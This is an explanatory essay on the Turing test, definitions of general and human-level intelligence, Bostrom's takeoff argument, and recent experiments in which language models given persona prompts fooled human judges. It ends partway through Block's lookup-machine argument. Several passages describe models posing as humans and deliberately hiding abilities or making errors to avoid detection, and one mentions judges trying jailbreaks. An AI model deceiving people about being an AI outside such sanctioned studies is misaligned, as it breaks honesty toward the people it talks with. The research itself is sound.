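# The Turing test, general intelligence, and Bostrom's claim that human-level AI is a waypoint

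## What did Turing propose, and what do "general intelligence" and "human-level" mean?

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge, using text alone, tries to tell a machine from a person. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, proposed it in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Many people have since assumed that when a machine passes the test, machines will have reached general intelligence, which means competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, rather than skill at one kind of task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writes about a different milestone, AI that matches human ability. He argues that whenever AI reaches this level, it will go on to far greater ability, probably quickly. People often discuss the two ideas together, but they use different definitions and need different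 evidence.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing says that answering it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd, so he replaces the question with a game.

The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B), and an interrogator of either sex (C). C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers so that C can't hear their voices. The man tries to mislead C. If C asks about hair, for example, he might claim to have a shingle cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though saying she is the woman won't help because the man can say the same.

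Turing then has a machine take the man's part. Instead of asking "Can machines think?", he asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as when a man and a woman play the game.

Turing chose typed communication because he wanted a sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Typing hides looks and voice but allows questions on almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game well would make mistakes deliberately, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

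Turing's paper is less clear about whom the machine should imitate than most retellings suggest. When Turing introduces the machine, B is still a woman, so on a strict reading the machine has to pass for a woman. Some pages later he gives B's part to a man. Most later writers use the simpler version, in which the machine poses as a human being and the human witness only has to be believed.

### Two forms of the test

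Turing described another version of the test on the BBC's Third Programme, with a jury in place of the lone interrogator (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*). The jury questions a single hidden player, who may be a computer or a person, and decides which it is (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025, *The Imitation Game According To Turing*).

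The two forms of the test now in use derive from these. In the **three-party test**, the judge talks to one human and one machine at once and must say which is the human. Experimenters report the machine's win rate, which is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of about 50%. In the **two-party test**, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine.

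The two-party form is easier to run than the three-party form, but its results are harder to interpret. If judges call a program human 55% of the time, that figure means little unless we know how often the same judges call real people human, which might be 60% or 90%. Turing saw a version of this problem when he noted that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that a judge with a single witness has to compare it with a mental picture of how people talk, whereas a judge with two witnesses can compare the machine with a real person. In the three-party form, a judge who picks the machine as the human also wrongly identifies the real person as the machine.

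### What Turing left open

Anyone who wants to run the test has to fill gaps in Turing's instructions. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024), in her encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing set no length for the game and did not say that it needs one. He also gave no number of games. Jones and Bergen credit him with suggesting five minutes. That figure is in the 1950 paper, but as part of a forecast of how well computers would play in about fifty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the forecast from the test and treats the time limit and pass mark as adjustable, which fits Turing's wording better.

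The pass mark matters more than the time limit. Some writers set it at a 30% win rate, because Turing's forecast gives an average interrogator no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly. Others require the machine to do at least as well as chance, which is 50%. Temtsin and colleagues return to the game between man and woman, and pass the machine if interrogators do no better against it than against a man posing as a woman. If men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine with a 35% win rate would pass by the forecast but fail by the other two standards.

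Turing was slightly more definite about judges. In his 1950 forecast he referred to an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he said that the jurors should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces this to a 1948 report in which Turing observed that people are seldom tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict. Experts would therefore be biased against the machine. Jones and Bergen note that it remains undecided which population the participants should come from, how much they should know about one another, and what incentive they should have to try hard. Jurors with money at stake might give quite different results from bored students.

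Scholars also disagree about how far engineers may prepare a machine for the game. Gonçalves holds that Turing meant to exclude any machine built specifically to pass, and cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing calls it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it grows into a structure planned beforehand. But in the 1950 paper Turing writes openly of a machine "programmed for playing the game", and in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* Proudfoot quotes him in 1952 allowing the computer "all sorts of tricks". Those passages make the stricter reading hard to sustain. The dispute now matters in practice because experimenters usually give a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) a persona prompt, which is a set of written instructions telling it what sort of person to play.

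Turing did not define thinking, and he said in the broadcast that he did not want to. Proudfoot and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both read him as claiming that success in the game is good grounds for saying that a machine thinks, but that failure does not show that it doesn't. Even a very clever machine would lose if it refused to lie and somebody asked whether it was a machine.

### General intelligence

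If the test does not define general intelligence, something else must, and there are several candidates. The most abstract leaves human beings out of the definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and programs without bodies. An IQ score will not serve, because it only places a person relative to a population, and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they had already put their idea in a sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula it reads:

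Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and an environment μ is any computable setting that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each additional bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum. A chess program gets rewards in a small fraction of these environments and almost none in the rest, so its overall score is tiny. An agent that can learn to act well in unfamiliar environments scores well even if it is never the best in any of them.

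*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to winning consensus. The definition has two drawbacks here. No procedure can compute K for every environment, so tests can only approximate the score. The formula also sets no threshold for "general" or "human" intelligence, so it can be used to rank two agents but not to date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that has general intelligence).

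Definitions that do set such a threshold nearly always base it on human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, counts an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its abilities and its skill at them. The paper adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people, which cover abilities such as reading and writing, memory and speed, and combines the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI more loosely as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

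*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and rejects both, arguing that human cognition is not general, since people are good at the particular things they happen to do. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. This is a fair objection to using "human" and "general" as synonyms. It is weaker against a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which lists specific abilities and can be useful even if a very different kind of mind would choose a different list.

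### Human level and superintelligence

Other definitions are based on the work an AI can do. In the sense relevant to Bostrom's argument, **human-level machine intelligence** is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical human worker. Stricter definitions replace "most" with "all", or the typical worker with the best in the profession, or both. Years of progress may separate the weakest definition from the strictest, so a forecast of "human-level AI" means little unless the forecaster says which one is meant.

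*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "performs at the level of a human" has no settled reference point, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has fixed the list of tasks, the way to combine the results or the resources each side may use. This is true, and it means nobody can prove that a given system is or is not at human level in general. An author can still choose a comparison group, a set of tasks and a pass mark, and state those choices.

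Bostrom uses **superintelligence** to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a system that is superhuman only at chess or arithmetic does not qualify. The vagueness of "human" matters less here, because an intellect far above every person in nearly every field would qualify no matter which person it was compared with.

GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, shows that a machine can meet one of these standards while failing another. When Jones and Bergen gave it a persona prompt, judges took it for the human in 59% of fifteen-minute three-party games. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 through their battery in the same year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which reviews rival definitions of AGI, reports that the systems in that study did not reach the level of a well-educated adult. They were strong on tasks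 that drew on knowledge but badly deficient in more basic functions, notably storing long-term memories. A fifteen-minute chat requires little long-term memory. Later systems may have reached the level of a well-educated adult.

### Three claims that people run together

Public discussion tends to treat three separate claims as one: that passing the Turing test shows general intelligence, that machines can surpass human level, and that AI will cross the human range quickly. The human range on a task is the span from a beginner or weak performer to the best human.

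The claim about the test concerns what an observer may conclude from a certain kind of conversation. It could be right even if no machine ever does much better than a clever person, or if machines pass the test and then take a century to improve further. It could also be wrong while both of the other claims are right, if the test rewarded charm and good timing and AI went on to surpass humanity by some other measure.

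Whether human level is a ceiling depends on what minds are possible, not on what any judge believes after a conversation. Even if minds far better than ours are possible, they might be very slow to build if each further gain takes more effort than the last.

Finally, AI might go from the level of a beginner to that of the best human within a few years and then stop, perhaps because it had learned everything that human examples could teach it. The human range would then be narrow, but there would still be a ceiling at the top of it. Bostrom is also interested in what happens beyond that range. He calls the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff, and says it may be slow, moderate or fast. Quick progress through the human range is some evidence about the takeoff, but the takeoff is a separate, later stage.

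The Turing test has little bearing on the claims about ceiling and speed, because it tests whether a machine can pass for a person. A machine with abilities far beyond a human's has to hide them to pass, as Turing's arithmetic example implied. Jones and Bergen found that their judges were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness did not know something.

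## Have machines passed the Turing test?

Language models have passed the three-party test in its usual form, with members of the public as judges and a few minutes of conversation. The best evidence is a set of experiments that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026. But the models passed reliably only when the experimenters told them what sort of person to play. The judges had no special training and no prize for guessing right, and the longest conversations lasted fifteen minutes.

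### Early claims

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program looks for keywords in the user's sentence and applies fixed rules to turn it into a reply, often a question a psychotherapist might ask. Some users treated ELIZA as though it understood them, and Weizenbaum objected to that view of his program. People still call the habit of seeing a mind in a simple program the "ELIZA effect."

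In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who tried to tell its interviews from those of real patients did about as well as guessing. The choice of character helped a great deal, because when a paranoid patient dodges a question or changes the subject, a doctor attributes it to the illness.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, had a similar advantage. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges at a London event that it was human after five-minute conversations. Critics pointed out that a child writing in a second language has an excuse for bad grammar, odd replies and gaps in knowledge. They also disputed the 30% pass mark, which the organisers had taken from Turing's forecast rather than his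 rules for the game.

### Language models before 2026

The largest test of language models used the two-party form. In 2023 Jannai and colleagues ran *Human or Not?*, an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designers gave the bots life stories, slang and deliberate flaws, and had some of them leave mid-game. Players judged correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a bot. The bots therefore passed as human 40% of the time, less often than real people, who must have passed more than 68% of the time to bring the overall figure up to 68%.

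Jones and Bergen also ran two-party tests. In the earlier one, judges called GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people. In a later experiment, GPT-4 reached 54% and its successor GPT-4o reached 77%.

Models of the same generation did badly in three-party tests. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports a test with no time limit in which GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, fooled only one participant. As a benchmark, the experimenters also ran Turing's original game, in which a man poses as a woman. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide in both games, and longer in the man-woman game, so Temtsin suggests that shorter time limits may explain why other researchers had reported passes.

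### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw the conversations with the human and the machine side by side, sent the first message in each, and had up to five minutes. The software limited messages to 300 characters and delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages.

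The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each played some games with a persona prompt and some without. The persona was a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. In the games without a persona, they still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it the rules and some recent news. For comparison, they also tested two weak systems, a modern copy of ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona.

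The win rates over 1,023 games were as follows:

| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate of 50% could mean that the machine is a perfect mimic, or that the judges were bored and clicked at random. The experiment included ELIZA to separate these possibilities. Judges in both groups picked the human over ELIZA far more often than chance would predict, so most of them were paying attention.

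GPT-4.5 with its persona had a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Llama's result is weaker. It beat chance with the online participants, but with students it won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Students may have had some ability to identify Llama that the experiment was too small to detect.

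Jones and Bergen then addressed the complaint about time by running 396 games, with 205 people from Prolific, in which judges had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation rose to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and it won 89 of 150 games (59%). Llama won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 17%.

The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among online participants, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%, though Llama's drop could easily be chance. But the judges still couldn't pick out either language model, so time pressure can't be the main reason that Jones and Bergen's results differ from Temtsin's. The models and their prompts are more likely explanations. GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, lost nearly four games in five in San Diego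 when it had no persona.

### What the judges asked

Turing expected judges to ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. They made small talk in 61%, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. (One game could include several approaches.) In 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. In 13% they checked whether the witness was aware of its situation, for example by asking about the weather or the layout of the game's screen.

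The popular approaches were less useful than some that judges rarely tried. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because models learn from vast amounts of writing about such experiences, so they can easily produce a convincing account of falling in love. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense, said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. The few who tried these tricks may also have been better judges to begin with, so the figures don't prove that the tricks themselves work.

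When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%), such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could only report a feeling. Verdicts were more reliable when the judge had noticed gaps in the witness's knowledge or how directly it dealt with questions.

Students did better than online participants. They asked more logic and maths questions, while online participants asked more about emotions and tried to get witnesses to say taboo things. But their questions can't explain the whole gap, because students were more accurate with all but one of the approaches. Jones and Bergen think shared background may have helped, since a student can check whether a witness knows current slang or where people eat lunch on campus. Even so, students chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student in 69% of games.

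The San Diego studies found no consistent evidence that people who know a lot about language models are harder to fool. Neither knowledge of the technology nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy consistently across the two five-minute studies, and neither predicted it in the fifteen-minute one.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

A machine can beat a person at seeming human because the judge can only compare each witness with an idea of how people write and an idea of how machines write. The machine wins if the judge thinks it writes more like a person, and less like a machine, than the human witness does.

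ELIZA occasionally won because some judges found it sarcastic or thought it was too rude to be an AI. They expected a chatbot to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, was neither. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the results, Bergen explains that the language models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, rather than by displaying knowledge.

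The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage because they did not receive GPT-4.5's instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who uses slang. Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

One can object that a machine with a 73% win rate can be distinguished from people, because judges who knew about the pattern could reverse their first impression every time and be right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a text chat, so one of two real people might also win most of their contests. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but it also means that the win rate depends on what the public expects of machines. Jones and Bergen accept that the results could change quickly as those expectations change.

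### The same games under different pass marks

Whether GPT-4.5 passed without its persona depends heavily on the criterion. It won 18 of 65 games with students and 32 of 76 with online participants, for a total of 50 of 141. The judges therefore identified the human correctly in 91 games, or 64.5%.

The judges were right 64.5% of the time, below the 70% in Turing's forecast, so the model passed if we use his forecast as a pass mark. But judges who were guessing would be right about half the time, and they would produce a result as lopsided as 91 right to 50 wrong less than once in a thousand experiments. The judges could tell GPT-4.5 from a person, though not reliably, so the model failed by the standard that Jones and Bergen use.

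The groups taken separately disagree as well:

| Judges | Correct identifications | Within Turing's 70%? | Statistically no better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 47 of 65 (72.3%) | No | No |
| Online participants | 44 of 76 (57.9%) | Yes | Yes |
| Both groups | 91 of 141 (64.5%) | Yes | No |

So GPT-4.5 without a persona, given nearly the same instructions, failed by both standards with one audience and passed by both with another. Reporting only that it "passed" or "failed" leaves out the audience, which decided the result.

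The 70% standard is also very lenient. Online participants correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in 72.6% of games, so a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of passing. GPT-4.5 with the persona meets both standards with both groups. The third standard, which compares the machine with a man playing the woman's part, can't be applied here because Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man and a woman.

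### The persona prompt

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, so it is reasonable to ask whether the credit for passing belongs to the model or to the researchers who worked out what would fool people.

Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt does not undermine the result. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and people wrote ELIZA's rules too. A model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a visible prompt.

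This is convincing on whether a machine can pass, but less so on what the model can do unaided. Bergen himself says in the university's announcement that the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a Finnish experiment that partly answers the question. The experimenters tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The suggested prompt called for a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, sometimes leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and dodges questions. It also warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement, which are common chatbot habits. The experimenters added only an instruction to match the length of the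 human's answer.

When asked, GPT-5.2 could evidently describe what would make it seem human. In the San Diego study, the models without a persona were told to pass as human but weren't asked to plan how, and they mostly failed to adopt a suitable manner on their own. Nobody has compared the two procedures on the same model, so the Finnish result may be due more to the newer model than to the planning step.

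### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen preregistered their prediction that GPT-5.2 would fail. Models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

The format differed from the one in San Diego. Each judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to the model, and then saw both answers together. The judge said which answer was human, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026.

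Researchers who use this method score it with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A verdict given with the lowest confidence counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and 0 if equal numbers are right and wrong. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03.

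That is almost exactly what guessing would produce, and the model passed by the rule the experimenters had set beforehand. But with only 36 verdicts, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. A ratio of 0.36 would mean 23 right, 10 wrong and 3 undecided, which most people would consider fairly good judging. The rule also makes it easier for a machine to pass in a small study, because it passes unless the judges do significantly better than chance, and a small sample rarely yields a significant result. Segersven and Henttonen did not test a weak program like ELIZA, which would have shown whether their judges could catch a poor imitation.

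The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score. Over 178 question rounds, judges who relied on language did clearly worse than chance, with a ratio of −0.35. In 23 of those rounds they cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right only twice. In most of the other 21, the model had written the colloquial answer. One judge chose an answer with a missing comma and a slangy verb form, while the real person had written a tidier reply about taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. These judges had a definite but outdated theory of what a machine could not write.

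Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes (0.14), or for known weaknesses of language models (0.29, though the evidence was borderline). In older games between humans, language was the most reliable clue, because outsiders tend to get the local way of speaking wrong.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes but contained less conversation than the fifteen-minute games in San Diego. Judges asked about five questions on average and spent much of the time waiting and answering somebody else's questions.

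Segersven had also taken part in a 2025 test among rock climbers, with Ilkka Arminen. The model knew the sport's slang and facts, but it could not talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear on the wall or the discipline of training. Climbers can ask about a shared experience that an average judge and witness don't have. The Finnish judges had only a country and a language in common, so they had fewer such questions to ask. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a pass in one community doesn't guarantee a pass in another.

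### Judges with more at stake or more to go on

Friends may be harder to fool than strangers. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which the judge must tell a person they know from an impostor. Ten groups of three acquaintances played it first, with no machines involved. Each round was worth $10, which the judge and the real target split if the judge was right and the impostor kept if the judge was wrong. Even with money at stake and a target they knew, judges were right in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

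The experimenters then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro impersonate one of them, using a decade of his private messages, a personality test, a profile of his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues served as judges. They chose the model over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the man himself over the model in 13 of 20.

Thirteen out of twenty is 65%, almost the same rate at which the San Diego judges identified GPT-4.5 without a persona. That rate was clear evidence over 141 games that the judges could tell the difference, but over 20 games it is compatible with luck, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore does not show that a machine passed for a man among his friends.

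The rules also kept friends from using their private knowledge of each other. Players in the human rounds had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers disqualified anyone who tried to settle the question by asking about private matters. A friend who could ask about last year's birthday present would surely do better. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related experiment in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a certain person. Current methods of imitation did far worse with acquaintances than with strangers.

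Di Maio and colleagues come closest to testing technically minded judges. They put 17 people, 13 of them from computing, into three-minute group chats with language models and asked everyone to name the humans. They report that the human judges were 72% accurate. That may reflect the models more than the judges' expertise, because the models were small, freely available ones that were easy to spot. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's and had about half as many spelling mistakes. In Finland, by contrast, the experimenters had removed length as a clue. With only four judges from outside computing, Di Maio and colleagues could not tell whether a technical background helped.

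Speech is harder for machines than text, at least in the one test so far, which *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. Judges heard dialogues from nine systems that listen and reply aloud, and gave 2,968 judgments. None of the systems passed, and the human judges were right about 73% of the time. Turing deliberately excluded the voice from his test, so this result does not count against a pass in the written game, but a written pass does not show that a machine could pass as human on the telephone.

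Using machines as judges hasn't helped so far. In the speech experiment, nine AI models that classified the same dialogues averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. Jones likewise found language models significantly worse than people at spotting AI in written conversations. More surprisingly, Jones also found that people who only read transcripts of earlier games did about as well as people who had asked the questions themselves. Untrained judges seem to gain little from being able to question a witness, which is supposed to be the main strength of Turing's design.

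Trained judges might identify the machine more often. Jones and Bergen list several experiments they had not run, including games with experts in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy, practice with feedback, and conversations of an hour or more. The long games are relevant to a well-known bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, whose rules call for interviews lasting hours. Practice may matter just as much, because the San Diego participants never learned after a round whether they had chosen correctly. A judge who trusted the wrong clue in the first game had no reason to drop it by the fourth.

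## Would passing the test show general intelligence?

Suppose a machine passed the test even though the judges were trained, had money at stake and could ask questions for a whole day. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about what that would prove, and some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligent". The philosopher Ned Block notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that people in this debate generally use it to mean able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than somebody else. General intelligence concerns how much a machine can do, and a machine might conceivably handle any task we gave it without thinking the way people do. An objection can therefore show that passing the test doesn't prove thought, yet do little to weaken passing as evidence of competence.

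### Judging minds by what they do

Turing thought we should judge whether a machine thinks by the same evidence we use for other people, which is what they say and do. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that nobody could meet this demand if we took it strictly, because the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks would be to be that machine or person. Two people could each believe that they alone had thoughts, and neither could refute the other. Instead of arguing about it forever, Turing says, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

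He added that examiners already play a version of his game in oral examinations, when they question a student to find out whether he understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. Turing imagines an examiner asking a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, and the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine that played back a recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not keep this up. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy contrivance if they went on long enough.

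The idea that conversation distinguishes minds from machines is much older than computers. In 1637, René Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to suit whatever people said to it, "as even the most dull-witted of men can do" (quoted in Kabbach, 2025, *Normality and the Turing Test*). He considered this a sure way to recognise a machine. Turing kept much the same criterion but expected machines to meet it.

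But our convention about other people rests on more than their behaviour. When a friend says that her tooth hurts, we also know that she has a body and brain like ours, and that we say such things when our own teeth hurt. With a machine we have only the words. A language model also learned those words from people who did have toothache, which gives us another explanation of why it uses them so well. Under Turing's argument, anyone who holds machines to a higher standard than people must justify doing so, but a critic can do that by pointing to differences in how the two learned to talk.

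The difference in construction matters less if we are asking about competence. We can find out whether a calculator adds correctly by giving it enough sums, without knowing what is inside it.

### A few questions about everything

A conversation can cover only a tiny part of what a person knows, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985) that a small sample is enough to infer general intelligence when nobody can prepare for it.

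He compares the Turing test to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that can offer all of these on any given day almost certainly has a great deal else, though nobody thinks the fish dish itself makes a city great. Checking for these four things is also quicker than inspecting every street.

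A judge can use similar probes in conversation. Dennett borrows one from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Readers take "they" to mean the group. If we change "advocated" to "feared", "they" becomes the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about parades, permits and what committees worry about. A judge can invent any number of such questions on any subject, so a programmer could never prepare a separate trick for each. The easiest way to pass would be to build a machine that really had the knowledge.

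Sampling works because a machine with large gaps in its competence is very unlikely to get through a long and varied interview. Suppose a machine can give good answers to 90% of the questions a judge might ask. If the judge picks questions independently and recognises every bad answer, the machine's chance of getting through n questions is 0.9ⁿ. That is about 35% for ten questions and 0.5% for fifty.

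Dennett defended the unrestricted game, with judges who tried hard, and warned against weakened versions of it. His city test could be gamed by a mayor who knew the list in advance and bought one Rembrandt, hired an orchestra and trained one cook. An open-ended conversation is supposed to prevent this, because the judge chooses the questions on the spot, but real judges are predictable. Most of those in San Diego made small talk, and the experimenters had picked the persona prompt by finding out what worked.

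Even if the judges are unpredictable, inferring general intelligence from conversation is much less safe with a machine than with a person. Dennett's probes work on cities because the things that make a city great usually occur together, and human abilities tend to as well. Someone who can discuss a sonnet intelligently can probably also remember tomorrow what she did today, learn a new job in a few months and find her way around an unfamiliar kitchen. We are used to inferring all of this from ten minutes of good conversation. But a machine may have acquired its abilities in a different order and by a different route, so it may have some without the others. GPT-5, for example, could pass for human despite its poor long-term memory.

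So the sampling argument is strong for any ability that the judge can sample. A machine that answers hard questions about medicine, law, cookery and football is competent at answering hard questions in those fields, however it does so. Whether it also has abilities that the questions didn't test depends on how closely those abilities correlate with the tested ones in machines of that kind, and we can learn that only by testing such machines in other ways.

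### The machine that looks up every answer

Block tried to show that even perfect conversation would not prove intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them on one person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. They load the list into a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on for the hour.

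The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a good pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games would be brilliant, but they would show nothing about his own skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

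He objects to one particular process, in which somebody else has done all the thinking beforehand. He accepts that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do but process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He also thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would deserve the credit for what it did with them, even though somebody built it.

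The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose that the judge and the machine take 20 turns between them, and that there are 10,000 sensible things to type at each turn. The number of possible conversations is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even at one atom per conversation, the list would use up everything there is. Block considers a more extravagant estimate, which allows 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, and arrives at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

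Block also describes a design that needs less storage, in which the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree and store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's ten turns then multiply the possibilities, which reduces the total from 10⁸⁰ to 10⁴⁰. Even if each reply took up only one atom of silicon, the machine would weigh nearly 500 billion tonnes. Ten more turns each for the judge and the machine would bring the total back to 10⁸⁰. The judge can also type nonsense, so 10,000 possibilities per turn is far too few.

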